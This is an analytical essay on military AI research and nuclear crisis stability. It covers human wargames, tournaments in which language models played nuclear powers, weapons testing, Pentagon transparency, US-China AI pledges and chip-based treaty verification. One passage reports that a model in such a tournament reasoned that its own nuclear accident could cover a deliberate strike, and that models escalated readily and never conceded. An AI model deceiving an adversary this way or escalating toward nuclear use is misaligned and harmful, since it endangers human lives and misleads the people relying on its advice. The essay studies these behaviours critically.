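Suppose a government has gained access to the computer network a rival uses to command its nuclear forces. In peacetime it can wait, but in a crisis the rival may disconnect equipment or change its procedures, and the government may lose its access. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, quoted in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), argue that a government would want to exploit a fleeting advantage like this quickly, with other forces ready to back it up. In Schelling's terms, the reward for striking first rises, but only while the access lasts. The government therefore has a reason to hurry even if the rival is doing nothing new.

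Schneider and her co-authors tested how people behave in this position. Their 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a country in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbour. The organisers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group learned that they could probably block the neighbour's nuclear launches by cyberattack, and another learned that the neighbour could probably block theirs. A third group learned both things, and the fourth learned neither. Nobody knew how long this cyber access would last. Most teams played a mild crisis and then a severe one, in which the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

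| What the team believed | Put nuclear forces on alert in the mild crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only it could block the other's launches | 41% | 21% |
| Each side could block the other's launches | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour could block launches | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could | 28% | 0% |

In the game, the vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious, and some players said they doubted their own weapons would work. Many theorists had expected these teams to be the most dangerous, because they might fire their weapons before losing control of them. Only teams that held the secret cyberweapon used nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence, since these teams had never used the cyberweapon and did not know how long it would last.

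The vulnerable teams created a slower danger. Several gave launch authority to lower commanders or automated it to make sure they could still retaliate. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Such orders, like the Soviet Perimetr system, make accidental war more likely.

These results should be treated with some caution. Only 9% of the teams in the severe crisis used nuclear weapons, so the last column of the table is based on about ten teams at most. The organisers also made the cyberweapon far more powerful than a real one is likely to be, unless the victim runs its nuclear forces through a very centralised network. A later paper, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that such networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

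### First-use failure

A new system can also escalate a crisis by failing. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, and killed three airmen. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, attributes this to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Britain knew that its ally had made a mistake. If the same thing happened to a rival's aircraft during a standoff, the rival would know only that it had lost the aircraft. It would have to decide whether to believe an apology, knowing that a government that had shot the aircraft down deliberately would also apologize.

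AI may make such failures harder to rule out beforehand. Engineers building software to recognise a nuclear attack have no collection of real attacks to train it on, so they have to simulate them. If a system passes 1,000 simulated tests without an error, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, but only in situations like the simulated ones. An enemy will try to create situations that the designers left out.

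A human supervisor provides some protection against machine errors. When the Soviet warning system reported an American attack in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the system had malfunctioned. But people supervise badly when a machine is usually right. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

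Horowitz expects this danger to change as a technology matures. People trust it too much at first, then too little after some failures, and with experience their expectations come to match what it can do. The danger is greatest early on, when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. Secrecy probably prolongs this stage because operators get little chance to practise, as happened with the French army's early machine gun. A capability a government saves for a surprise may therefore get its first real test during a crisis.

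The main counterargument is that armed forces want their weapons to work, test new systems strictly and dislike giving up control, especially over nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to expect caution in peacetime, but a government that is losing a war may be less willing to finish testing a promising system before using it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) recommends studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly forces or civilians, and assessing how new systems might cause escalation.

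### The CSIS experiment

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the most direct test so far of how people behave when they do not know what a rival's AI can do. In two tabletop exercises in early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the leaders of Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

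The organisers split the players into two groups at random and gave both the same briefing except for one intelligence estimate. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces, intelligence agencies and foreign policy, and that the two sides were about equal. The other group knew that Purple had such AI, but not how capable it was or how Purple's leaders used it. Unknown to the players, Purple followed a script in which it escalated every round, whatever they did.

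The game opened with a crisis but no fighting. Each player picked three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). The groups did not differ significantly in the kind or severity of the measures they chose. In discussion, the uninformed players put more emphasis on diplomacy, because they wanted to deal with Purple's leaders directly and not leave matters to its algorithms. But they picked the mildest measures, mostly diplomatic and intelligence ones, only 4 times, compared with 10 times in the informed group, and level-3 measures 23 times, compared with 14. CSIS interprets the level-3 choices as attempts to probe what Purple could do.

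Purple then fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's military advisers. Each player chose a military response and a target within Purple's forces, such as its sensors, communications, decision-making systems or weapons. The groups again did not differ significantly, though the informed players leaned towards attacking Purple's decision-making systems, hoping to slow the crisis, and the uninformed players towards attacking its weapons.

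In the last round, Purple launched a large conventional attack. It hit Green's early-warning radars, satellites and main bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back. Both groups judged the risk of nuclear escalation about the same, but the uninformed players chose a significantly harsher conventional response. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or hitting hard enough to make the enemy stop, which they saw as making up for what they did not know. The informed players preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

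That difference might be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups, and only this one was statistically significant. If knowing about Purple's AI had no effect, the chance that at least one of six independent comparisons would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

The experiment was also too small for its negative results to prove much. If ignorance doubled the share of players who chose an option, from 30% to 60%, a standard test with about 15 players in each group would miss the effect more than half the time. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of the answers.

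Because Purple followed a script, the experiment cannot show whether the harsher response would have ended the war or widened it. It also cannot support one of CSIS's broader conclusions, that the results are evidence against AI being inherently escalatory. Purple had AI in both groups, so the experiment tested only the effect of knowing about a rival's AI. CSIS acknowledges that the experiment needs more players, including more from outside the United States, and more levels of AI capability to compare.

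### Nuclear crises played by AI

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with large language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

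In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold for using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and 76% reached threats against cities. The 95% figure may slightly overstate actual use, because Payne counts every action above that threshold, including two that are threats. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The percentages in the table count each model's game against itself twice, once for each side.

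| Model | Games with battlefield nuclear use or worse | Games with threats against cities or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. Nine games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 played five of the open-ended games, including one against itself, and crossed the nuclear threshold in one of the five. It crossed the threshold in all eight of its games with deadlines. In one of these, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes on the last turn.

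Payne admits that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. This is a serious problem, because the scenarios with deadlines also encouraged nuclear use in other ways. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another, defeat would destroy the regime, so "all options must be considered".

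The scoring encouraged escalation in every game, because the side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Escalation also harmed no real people, since the populations were fictional.

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model made a nuclear-level move, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing the move with one up to three steps higher. Only the model that had the accident knew about it. The LessWrong essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents and objects that they could only make matters worse. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks, both by GPT-5.2, which had chosen less extreme actions, while Gemini chose to make the third.

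The accidents still help in thinking about first-use failure. In several games, Claude wrote that its own accident could serve as cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because the opponent would probably assume both were planned. A real government could be tempted to do the same, and an opponent who realised this would have less reason to believe a sincere explanation that an accident was unintended.

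Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflict. They plausibly attribute the escalation to the models' training on published writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. In the severe crisis, 9% of Schneider's human teams used nuclear weapons, but that game had different rules and no live opponent, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

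Payne's games also did not test unknown capabilities. Every turn, each model received an estimate of both sides' conventional and nuclear strength, but it had to infer the other side's intentions.

### One model in three tests

Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with different scoring, but two later studies tested GPT-5.2 in other nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to choose one of five responses to each of 76 crises written by specialists. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the final move of a strategy game against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians and stated that the country's leaders expected to win.

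| Test | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | Crossed the threshold in 1 of 5 games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Crossed the threshold in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, one move against a defenceless enemy | Launched 93–100% of the time |
| Jensen and colleagues, one choice from five options | Less than 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in another. Payne's two-player games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 32 decisions. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 48% of games would include at least one. That is only half of Payne's figure, and differences in scoring and scenarios probably explain much of the rest.

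Wording had a smaller effect in the benchmark. When Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear threat or attack about 4 percentage points more often. This is weak evidence that alarming language alone does not explain the effect of Payne's deadlines. The country the model advised mattered more than the wording. Averaged over all eight models, the rate of nuclear threats and attacks was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

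The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. Touchent found that the launch rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version of the model Payne used, fell from 93% to 37% when it had to reason in Japanese instead of English about an enemy it was already beating.

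These findings matter because armed forces are starting to use language models for analysis and advice, even though seven of the nine nuclear states have said that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. A defence ministry that tested a model in only one of these ways could badly misjudge the model's advice in a crisis. A rival trying to predict that advice would know even less. Developers have since replaced the three models Payne tested, so the exact rates are out of date. Studies from 2024 found similar tendencies in older models, and one found that models could be more aggressive than human experts.

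### Does AI give leaders more information or less time?

Some analysts expect AI to calm crises by giving leaders more information. CSIS argues that if algorithms reduce uncertainty about what a rival is doing, they should support deterrence. Some players in its experiment reasoned that because wars are rare, software trained on past events should treat a new reconnaissance flight as routine, whereas a frightened general might see it as the start of an attack.

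The opposing argument is that AI could leave leaders too little time to think. Armed forces want AI partly to act faster than an enemy can respond. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war that quickly may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning or let commanders fire them. People under time pressure also tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgements.

AI can increase or reduce the time leaders have to decide how to respond to an attack. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 minutes to confirm the warning, and orders take 5 minutes to reach the forces. Leaders then have 15 minutes to decide. AI that confirms the warning in 4 minutes gives them 21. But if the enemy's new missiles arrive in 20 minutes, leaders have 11 minutes with the AI and 5 without it. The result depends on whether AI speeds up the warning more than new weapons speed up the attack, and on whether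 leaders use any extra minutes to check that the warning is real.

The evidence for the speed argument is thin. Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns but not how long the models could think about each one, so the games aren't evidence of how human leaders act when they have to hurry. Schneider's vulnerable teams did delegate and automate launches, which fits the argument, but they feared losing control of their weapons, not running out of time. The informed players in the CSIS experiment clearly worried about speed, since they wanted to attack Purple's decision-making systems to slow the crisis down. Such an attack could easily speed the crisis up if Purple thought it was meant to prevent retaliation.

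Evidence is mixed on whether information calms crises. In the CSIS experiment, players who knew more about Purple's AI responded less harshly to large-scale attacks. In Schneider's game, teams that knew how to disable the enemy's nuclear forces were the most aggressive, while uncertainty made other teams careful.

The two results are compatible because the players learned different things. CSIS told its informed players that the rival's AI was about as good as their own, which removed a reason for fear. Schneider told some teams about a weakness in the rival's forces, which gave them a reason to attack. More information is therefore likely to calm a crisis when it corrects an exaggerated fear, and to make it worse when it reveals a weakness to attack. AI that improves intelligence could have both effects at once.

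Horowitz thinks the evidence cannot yet settle the dispute, because armed forces have only begun to add modern AI to nuclear systems. He expects much to depend on how sure each country is that it could retaliate after an attack. Confident countries have little reason to accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed. A country that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate.

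A better experiment could use four groups, like Schneider's. Some players would get good information about a rival's AI and others none, and half of each set would have an hour to decide and the other half ten minutes. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but the European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* urges governments to fund more experimental wargames with human players.

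## Can these programmes be made less dangerous?

DARPA and similar agencies could reduce some of these dangers themselves by choosing projects differently and testing the results more carefully. But much of the danger comes from what rivals believe about secret work. This danger depends on how much a government publishes, what it agrees with its rivals, and how badly each side thinks it would suffer from the other's breakthrough.

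### Choosing and reviewing projects

The simplest change would be to spend more on defensive research and publish more of the results. This would address the suspicion that can start a race, because foreign scientists could examine the work and even use it. DARPA already does this in some programmes, including GARD and the AI Cyber Challenge, and since 1985 American policy has been to leave fundamental research unclassified wherever possible. However, the agency gives up the chance to surprise anyone with what it publishes.

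Openness also has limited benefit, because a rival who reads everything published about GARD still doesn't know what DARPA's classified budget pays for. In some models of a race, a government becomes more reckless when it learns that a rival is close behind, so an agency might do better to publish a project's purpose and safeguards than its progress.

Before funding a project, an agency could also consider how a rival is likely to react. No major defence research agency appears to do this routinely, at least in public. Existing reviews serve other purposes. Lawyers check whether new weapons are legal. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, mainly to make sure that commanders can control them. Most DARPA research happens before the first of these two reviews.

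In 1975 the US Congress began to require "arms control impact statements" with budget requests for nuclear weapons programmes and for other military programmes costing more than $50 million a year or $250 million in total. The rule covered research, as well as cheaper programmes that officials thought might significantly affect arms control. Members of Congress complained that the first statements were too thin to be useful. The departments requesting the money also wrote the statements, so they had an obvious reason to make them reassuring. Congress dropped the requirement in the 1990s. If DARPA still runs about 250 programmes on roughly $4 billion a year, the average one costs about $16 million a year, so most would fall below the cost threshold if the rule were revived.

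A better review would need reviewers who do not work for the sponsor and someone with the power to refuse a project. Critics of Insect Allies, for example, asked why DARPA wanted insects to carry the plant viruses when farmers could spray them, and DARPA answered that not every farmer has the equipment. An outside reviewer could have raised the question before the first contract, when the design was still easy to change.

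Such reviews would slow down an agency that values quick decisions, and more people would learn its secrets. They would also involve a lot of guessing. Nobody reviewing the ARPANET in the 1960s could have predicted how the internet would affect espionage, but it is easy to see that software for tracking missile submarines might frighten a country that relies on them. Reviews would therefore be most useful for projects with a clear military purpose. An agency could repeat them at the milestones where it already decides whether to continue a project.

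### Testing and ethics

Testing a new system before handover addresses a different danger, that it will fail in its first real use and start or worsen a crisis. DARPA tests some systems carefully. Its AI fighter pilots flew with human safety pilots on board, and in 2025 it started a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses.

Thorough testing is slow and expensive, and much of it happens after DARPA's involvement ends. An independent Pentagon office oversees the testing of major weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, to save money and remove what he considered duplicated work. The armed forces still run their own tests, but fewer independent staff now check them.

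DARPA has also tried to measure whether autonomous systems behave ethically. By late 2024 it had hired seven contractors for ASIMOV, a programme that develops benchmarks rather than weapons. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a given system is to handle it. Attacking a lone tank in a desert, for instance, is ethically easier than attacking the same tank beside a hospital in fog. If the benchmarks work, a commander could use a system in the first case and forbid it in the second. DARPA has also appointed the law professor Rebecca Crootof as a visiting scholar to help its managers think about the ethical, legal and social effects of their programmes.

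These efforts could prevent accidents and unlawful attacks, but they mostly concern whether a machine does what its own side intends. A system that tracked a rival's nuclear missiles exactly as intended could do well on such a benchmark and still make a crisis more dangerous. In 2014 the National Academies went further in advice commissioned by DARPA, suggesting that people planning military research consider its effects on adversaries as well as on soldiers and civilians.

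### The Super Intelligence Office

Public accountability can help with both problems, since outsiders may notice a badly tested system or an alarming programme that insiders have missed. In November 2026 the Pentagon became less open about the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supplies much of its AI and which it renamed the Super Intelligence Office on the 13th of that month. President Trump had ordered all federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", arguing that this would commit the government to developing the technology faster than its adversaries.

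Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, called the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going", using the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Stanley also said in the announcement that the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

The office will continue its existing programmes under the new name, which does not mark a technical milestone. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that does not yet exist. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

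The office has also removed officials' names from the leadership page of its website, which by late November listed only Stanley and a deputy, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence, and gave Vincent no current account of how the office is organised. The department has explained the new name but has not publicly explained why these details are missing.

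Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, and other critics argued that Congress, companies and the troops who use the software need to know who runs a programme like Maven and is accountable for it. A former military official warned that without transparency there was a real risk of people misusing AI. The Pentagon could reply that spies and hackers target named officials, though it does not seem to have made this argument.

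The critics worried mainly about accountability at home, but rivals also read these announcements. Stanley promised to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" for "decisive military superiority across every domain". A well-informed Chinese analyst should learn very little from the name, because Trump's order applies to every agency. But with less public information about the office's work, it is harder to show that the promise is mostly publicity.

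Public scrutiny can stop a programme without stopping the research. In 2002 DARPA began Total Information Awareness, which aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. After an outcry over privacy, Congress cut off most of the money in 2003, but some of the work continued under secret intelligence budgets. Accountability for classified programmes therefore depends on the members of Congress who are allowed to see them, and on whether those members receive an independent assessment.

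### Pledges and talks

Governments have made several promises about how they will use military AI. In one, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This addresses the danger that a frightened government will automate its launch orders. It has almost no effect on research agencies, because it doesn't limit what they study or how much AI advises the person who decides. It also includes no way to verify that either country is complying.

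The United States launched a broader set of promises in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing countries promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control of nuclear decisions, but the final text left this out.

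In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that the UN has since added a forum for these discussions. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports wide support for a separate resolution on weapons that choose their own targets.

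Binding rules have been much harder to agree on. In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged a conference of more than 120 states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). The United States, Russia and other large arms producers resisted. The final agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Even a strong treaty on these weapons would not cover the research that leads to them.

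The United States and China have made slightly more progress with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which refer to "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. Such differences can matter. Experts from the two countries who have met unofficially since 2019 found that they needed parallel lists of definitions, which became Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

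Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In the same interview, covered in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the rule as applying to "major" military actions. The broader version might forbid a ship's automatic defences from firing at an incoming missile, while the narrower one would permit that and much else. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

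In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Lonergan regards the September agreements as confidence-building measures because nobody can enforce or verify them. Such measures are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. The agreements would not slow research in either country, but they could still help in a crisis. American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

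A prompt warning through the incident channel could help governments judge whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Suppose a government thinks the two are equally likely. If the other side apologises only after being caught, that is weak evidence of an accident, because an attacker might apologise too. If 90% of innocent governments and 60% of attackers would do so, the apology raises the chance of an accident only to 60%. But suppose the other side reports the incident before anyone has noticed it. If half of innocent governments and only 5% of attackers would do that, the chance of an accident rises to about 91%.

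The channel works only if people use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American Secretary of Defense. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert. Trade negotiators now handle most of the two countries' AI diplomacy, so trade matters such as export controls will probably get more attention, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. In May, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended moving talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where specialists could deal with the details.

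Traditional arms control offers little to build on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on AI or nuclear forces separately.

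### Why research is harder to limit than weapons

None of these agreements limits research, partly because of a lack of will. Elsa Kania wrote in a 2020 paper for Brookings that armed forces were unwilling to accept serious limits on developing AI because the technology might give them an advantage later. Even governments that wanted such limits would struggle to check whether others were complying.

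Inspectors can count and measure deployed missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for trained AI models. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but experts would not all accept the results as proof of what it will do.

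Arms control negotiators have long known that research is hard to police. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned the development of space-based missile defences, but the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate that the ban began only when a prototype reached field testing. Each side could observe the other's field tests by satellite but could not see into its laboratories. A government may do much of its AI testing in simulation, so even a ban that began at field testing would be hard to police. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons but has no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly employed thousands of people to develop such weapons.

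Military AI research also overlaps with civilian work. The same model may write software for a bank and plan an air campaign, so a ban on the research would cover both. Companies do most AI research, and the technology may change greatly while diplomats are still negotiating. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for full arms control, and that AI researchers should help invent better ways to check compliance while governments start with confidence-building measures.

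### Proving limits with hardware

For arms control, computer chips are the part of AI research most like missiles, because inspectors can count them and companies make the best ones in a few advanced factories. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a study of how chips could help verify an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device that holds an AI chip and a second processor, sealed in a case that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The second processor monitors the AI chip and can produce statements about its work that outsiders can verify. It could also stop the chip from breaking an agreed rule.

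Suppose a treaty forbids training any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A country has 10,000 registered chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and uses all of them to train one model for 100 days. Each chip reports how long it worked on that model, which gives a total of about 8.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. The country can prove that it stayed under the limit without revealing the model or the data, much as the neutron measurements did not require inspectors to take a warhead apart.

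Both countries would first have to trust the device. Each might suspect the other of hiding a way to cheat in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it together or, if trust is too low for that, having each side build its own monitoring processor. The device would contain both processors and lock if their results differed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices.

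Sampling one device in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of catching, at this stage, a country that slipped 1,000 rigged devices into the supply. The chance falls to about 1% if the country slipped in only ten, and a single device might be enough to smuggle a powerful trained model out of the system. Cameras, shipment tracking and spies would provide further chances to catch a cheat.

Cheats could also avoid the monitored devices. A government might make chips in a secret factory or stockpile ordinary ones made before the agreement. Aarne and Petrie accept that small unregistered clusters would probably escape monitoring, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models because these need enormous numbers of chips.

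That would help against a race to superintelligence much more than against surprise-seeking research in general. A hundred chips running for ten days do a thousandth of the work in the example, which may be enough to train an autopilot or a program that recognises missile trucks. A limit on training also would not reveal a new military use for an already trained model. The system does not yet exist in the form an international agreement would need. Building it would be a natural defensive project for DARPA, although if the system worked, the agency would have to accept monitoring of some of its own computers.

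### Riding out a breakthrough

No agreement will prevent every surprise, so a government can also try to make surprises less damaging. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it and then respond, without having to fire first. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to the race for AGI in their *AGI Rideout* strategy of April 2026. They think the race is dangerous largely because each country expects whoever gets AGI first to gain a huge and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to quickly counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

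The earlier example of a preventive attack shows why better preparation could help. A state with 0.5 would keep 0.4 after a war but only 0.2 after a rival's success, so it attacked if it put the chance of success above one third. If preparation let it keep 0.35 after a rival's success, it would attack only if it put that chance above two thirds. If it could be sure of keeping more than 0.4, it would never have reason to attack. Preparation would also reduce what the rival gains by succeeding first.

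Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's economic gain from AI depends on the damage as well as the benefits, because complex technology regularly causes accidents. Suppose the leader in AI earns 10 a year from it but loses 4 to accidents and misuse, while a better-prepared country earns 8 and loses 1. The second country comes out ahead, 7 to 6. A government that accepted this argument would have less reason to cut corners to be first.

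One objection is that nobody can prepare for a capability they have not imagined. *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (Chase and Marcellino, 2025) considers AI "wonder weapons" that could overwhelm cyber defences. If one worked, years of patching software might give no protection.

This is a serious weakness, but it does not defeat the strategy. In the example, if the preparations have a one-in-five chance of failing completely and leaving the state with 0.2 as before, the state keeps 0.32 on average when its rival succeeds. It then attacks only if the rival's chance of success is above about 56%. Even if the preparations are as likely to fail as to work, the threshold is about 44%, still higher than the original one third.

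Some preparations also work against attacks nobody has foreseen. In the 2010s DARPA's HACMS programme wrote control software for an uncrewed helicopter, with mathematical proofs that parts of it would behave as designed. DARPA then gave hackers access to one part of the system, and they could not take over the flight controls from there. Such a proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones no hacker has thought of. It does not cover a flaw in the chip or a bribed engineer, and software proofs would not help a submarine that a rival had learned to track. Nuclear forces would still need the varied ways of retaliating that Generous and colleagues suggest.

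A government could also trust its preparations too much and stop looking for surprises, which would leave it worse off than an anxious one. A rival may struggle to tell these preparations from plans for an attack. Weapons that counter a rival's AI might be useful in a first strike, and a country that can absorb retaliation may seem readier to start a war.

Making the United States more resilient would give it less reason to fear a Chinese breakthrough, but China would fear an American one as much as before unless it became more resilient too. Washington would not want to help China protect everything, but it might benefit if Chinese hospitals, power stations and nuclear command networks were harder to hack. The public tools from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge may already be helping to protect the hospitals and power stations.
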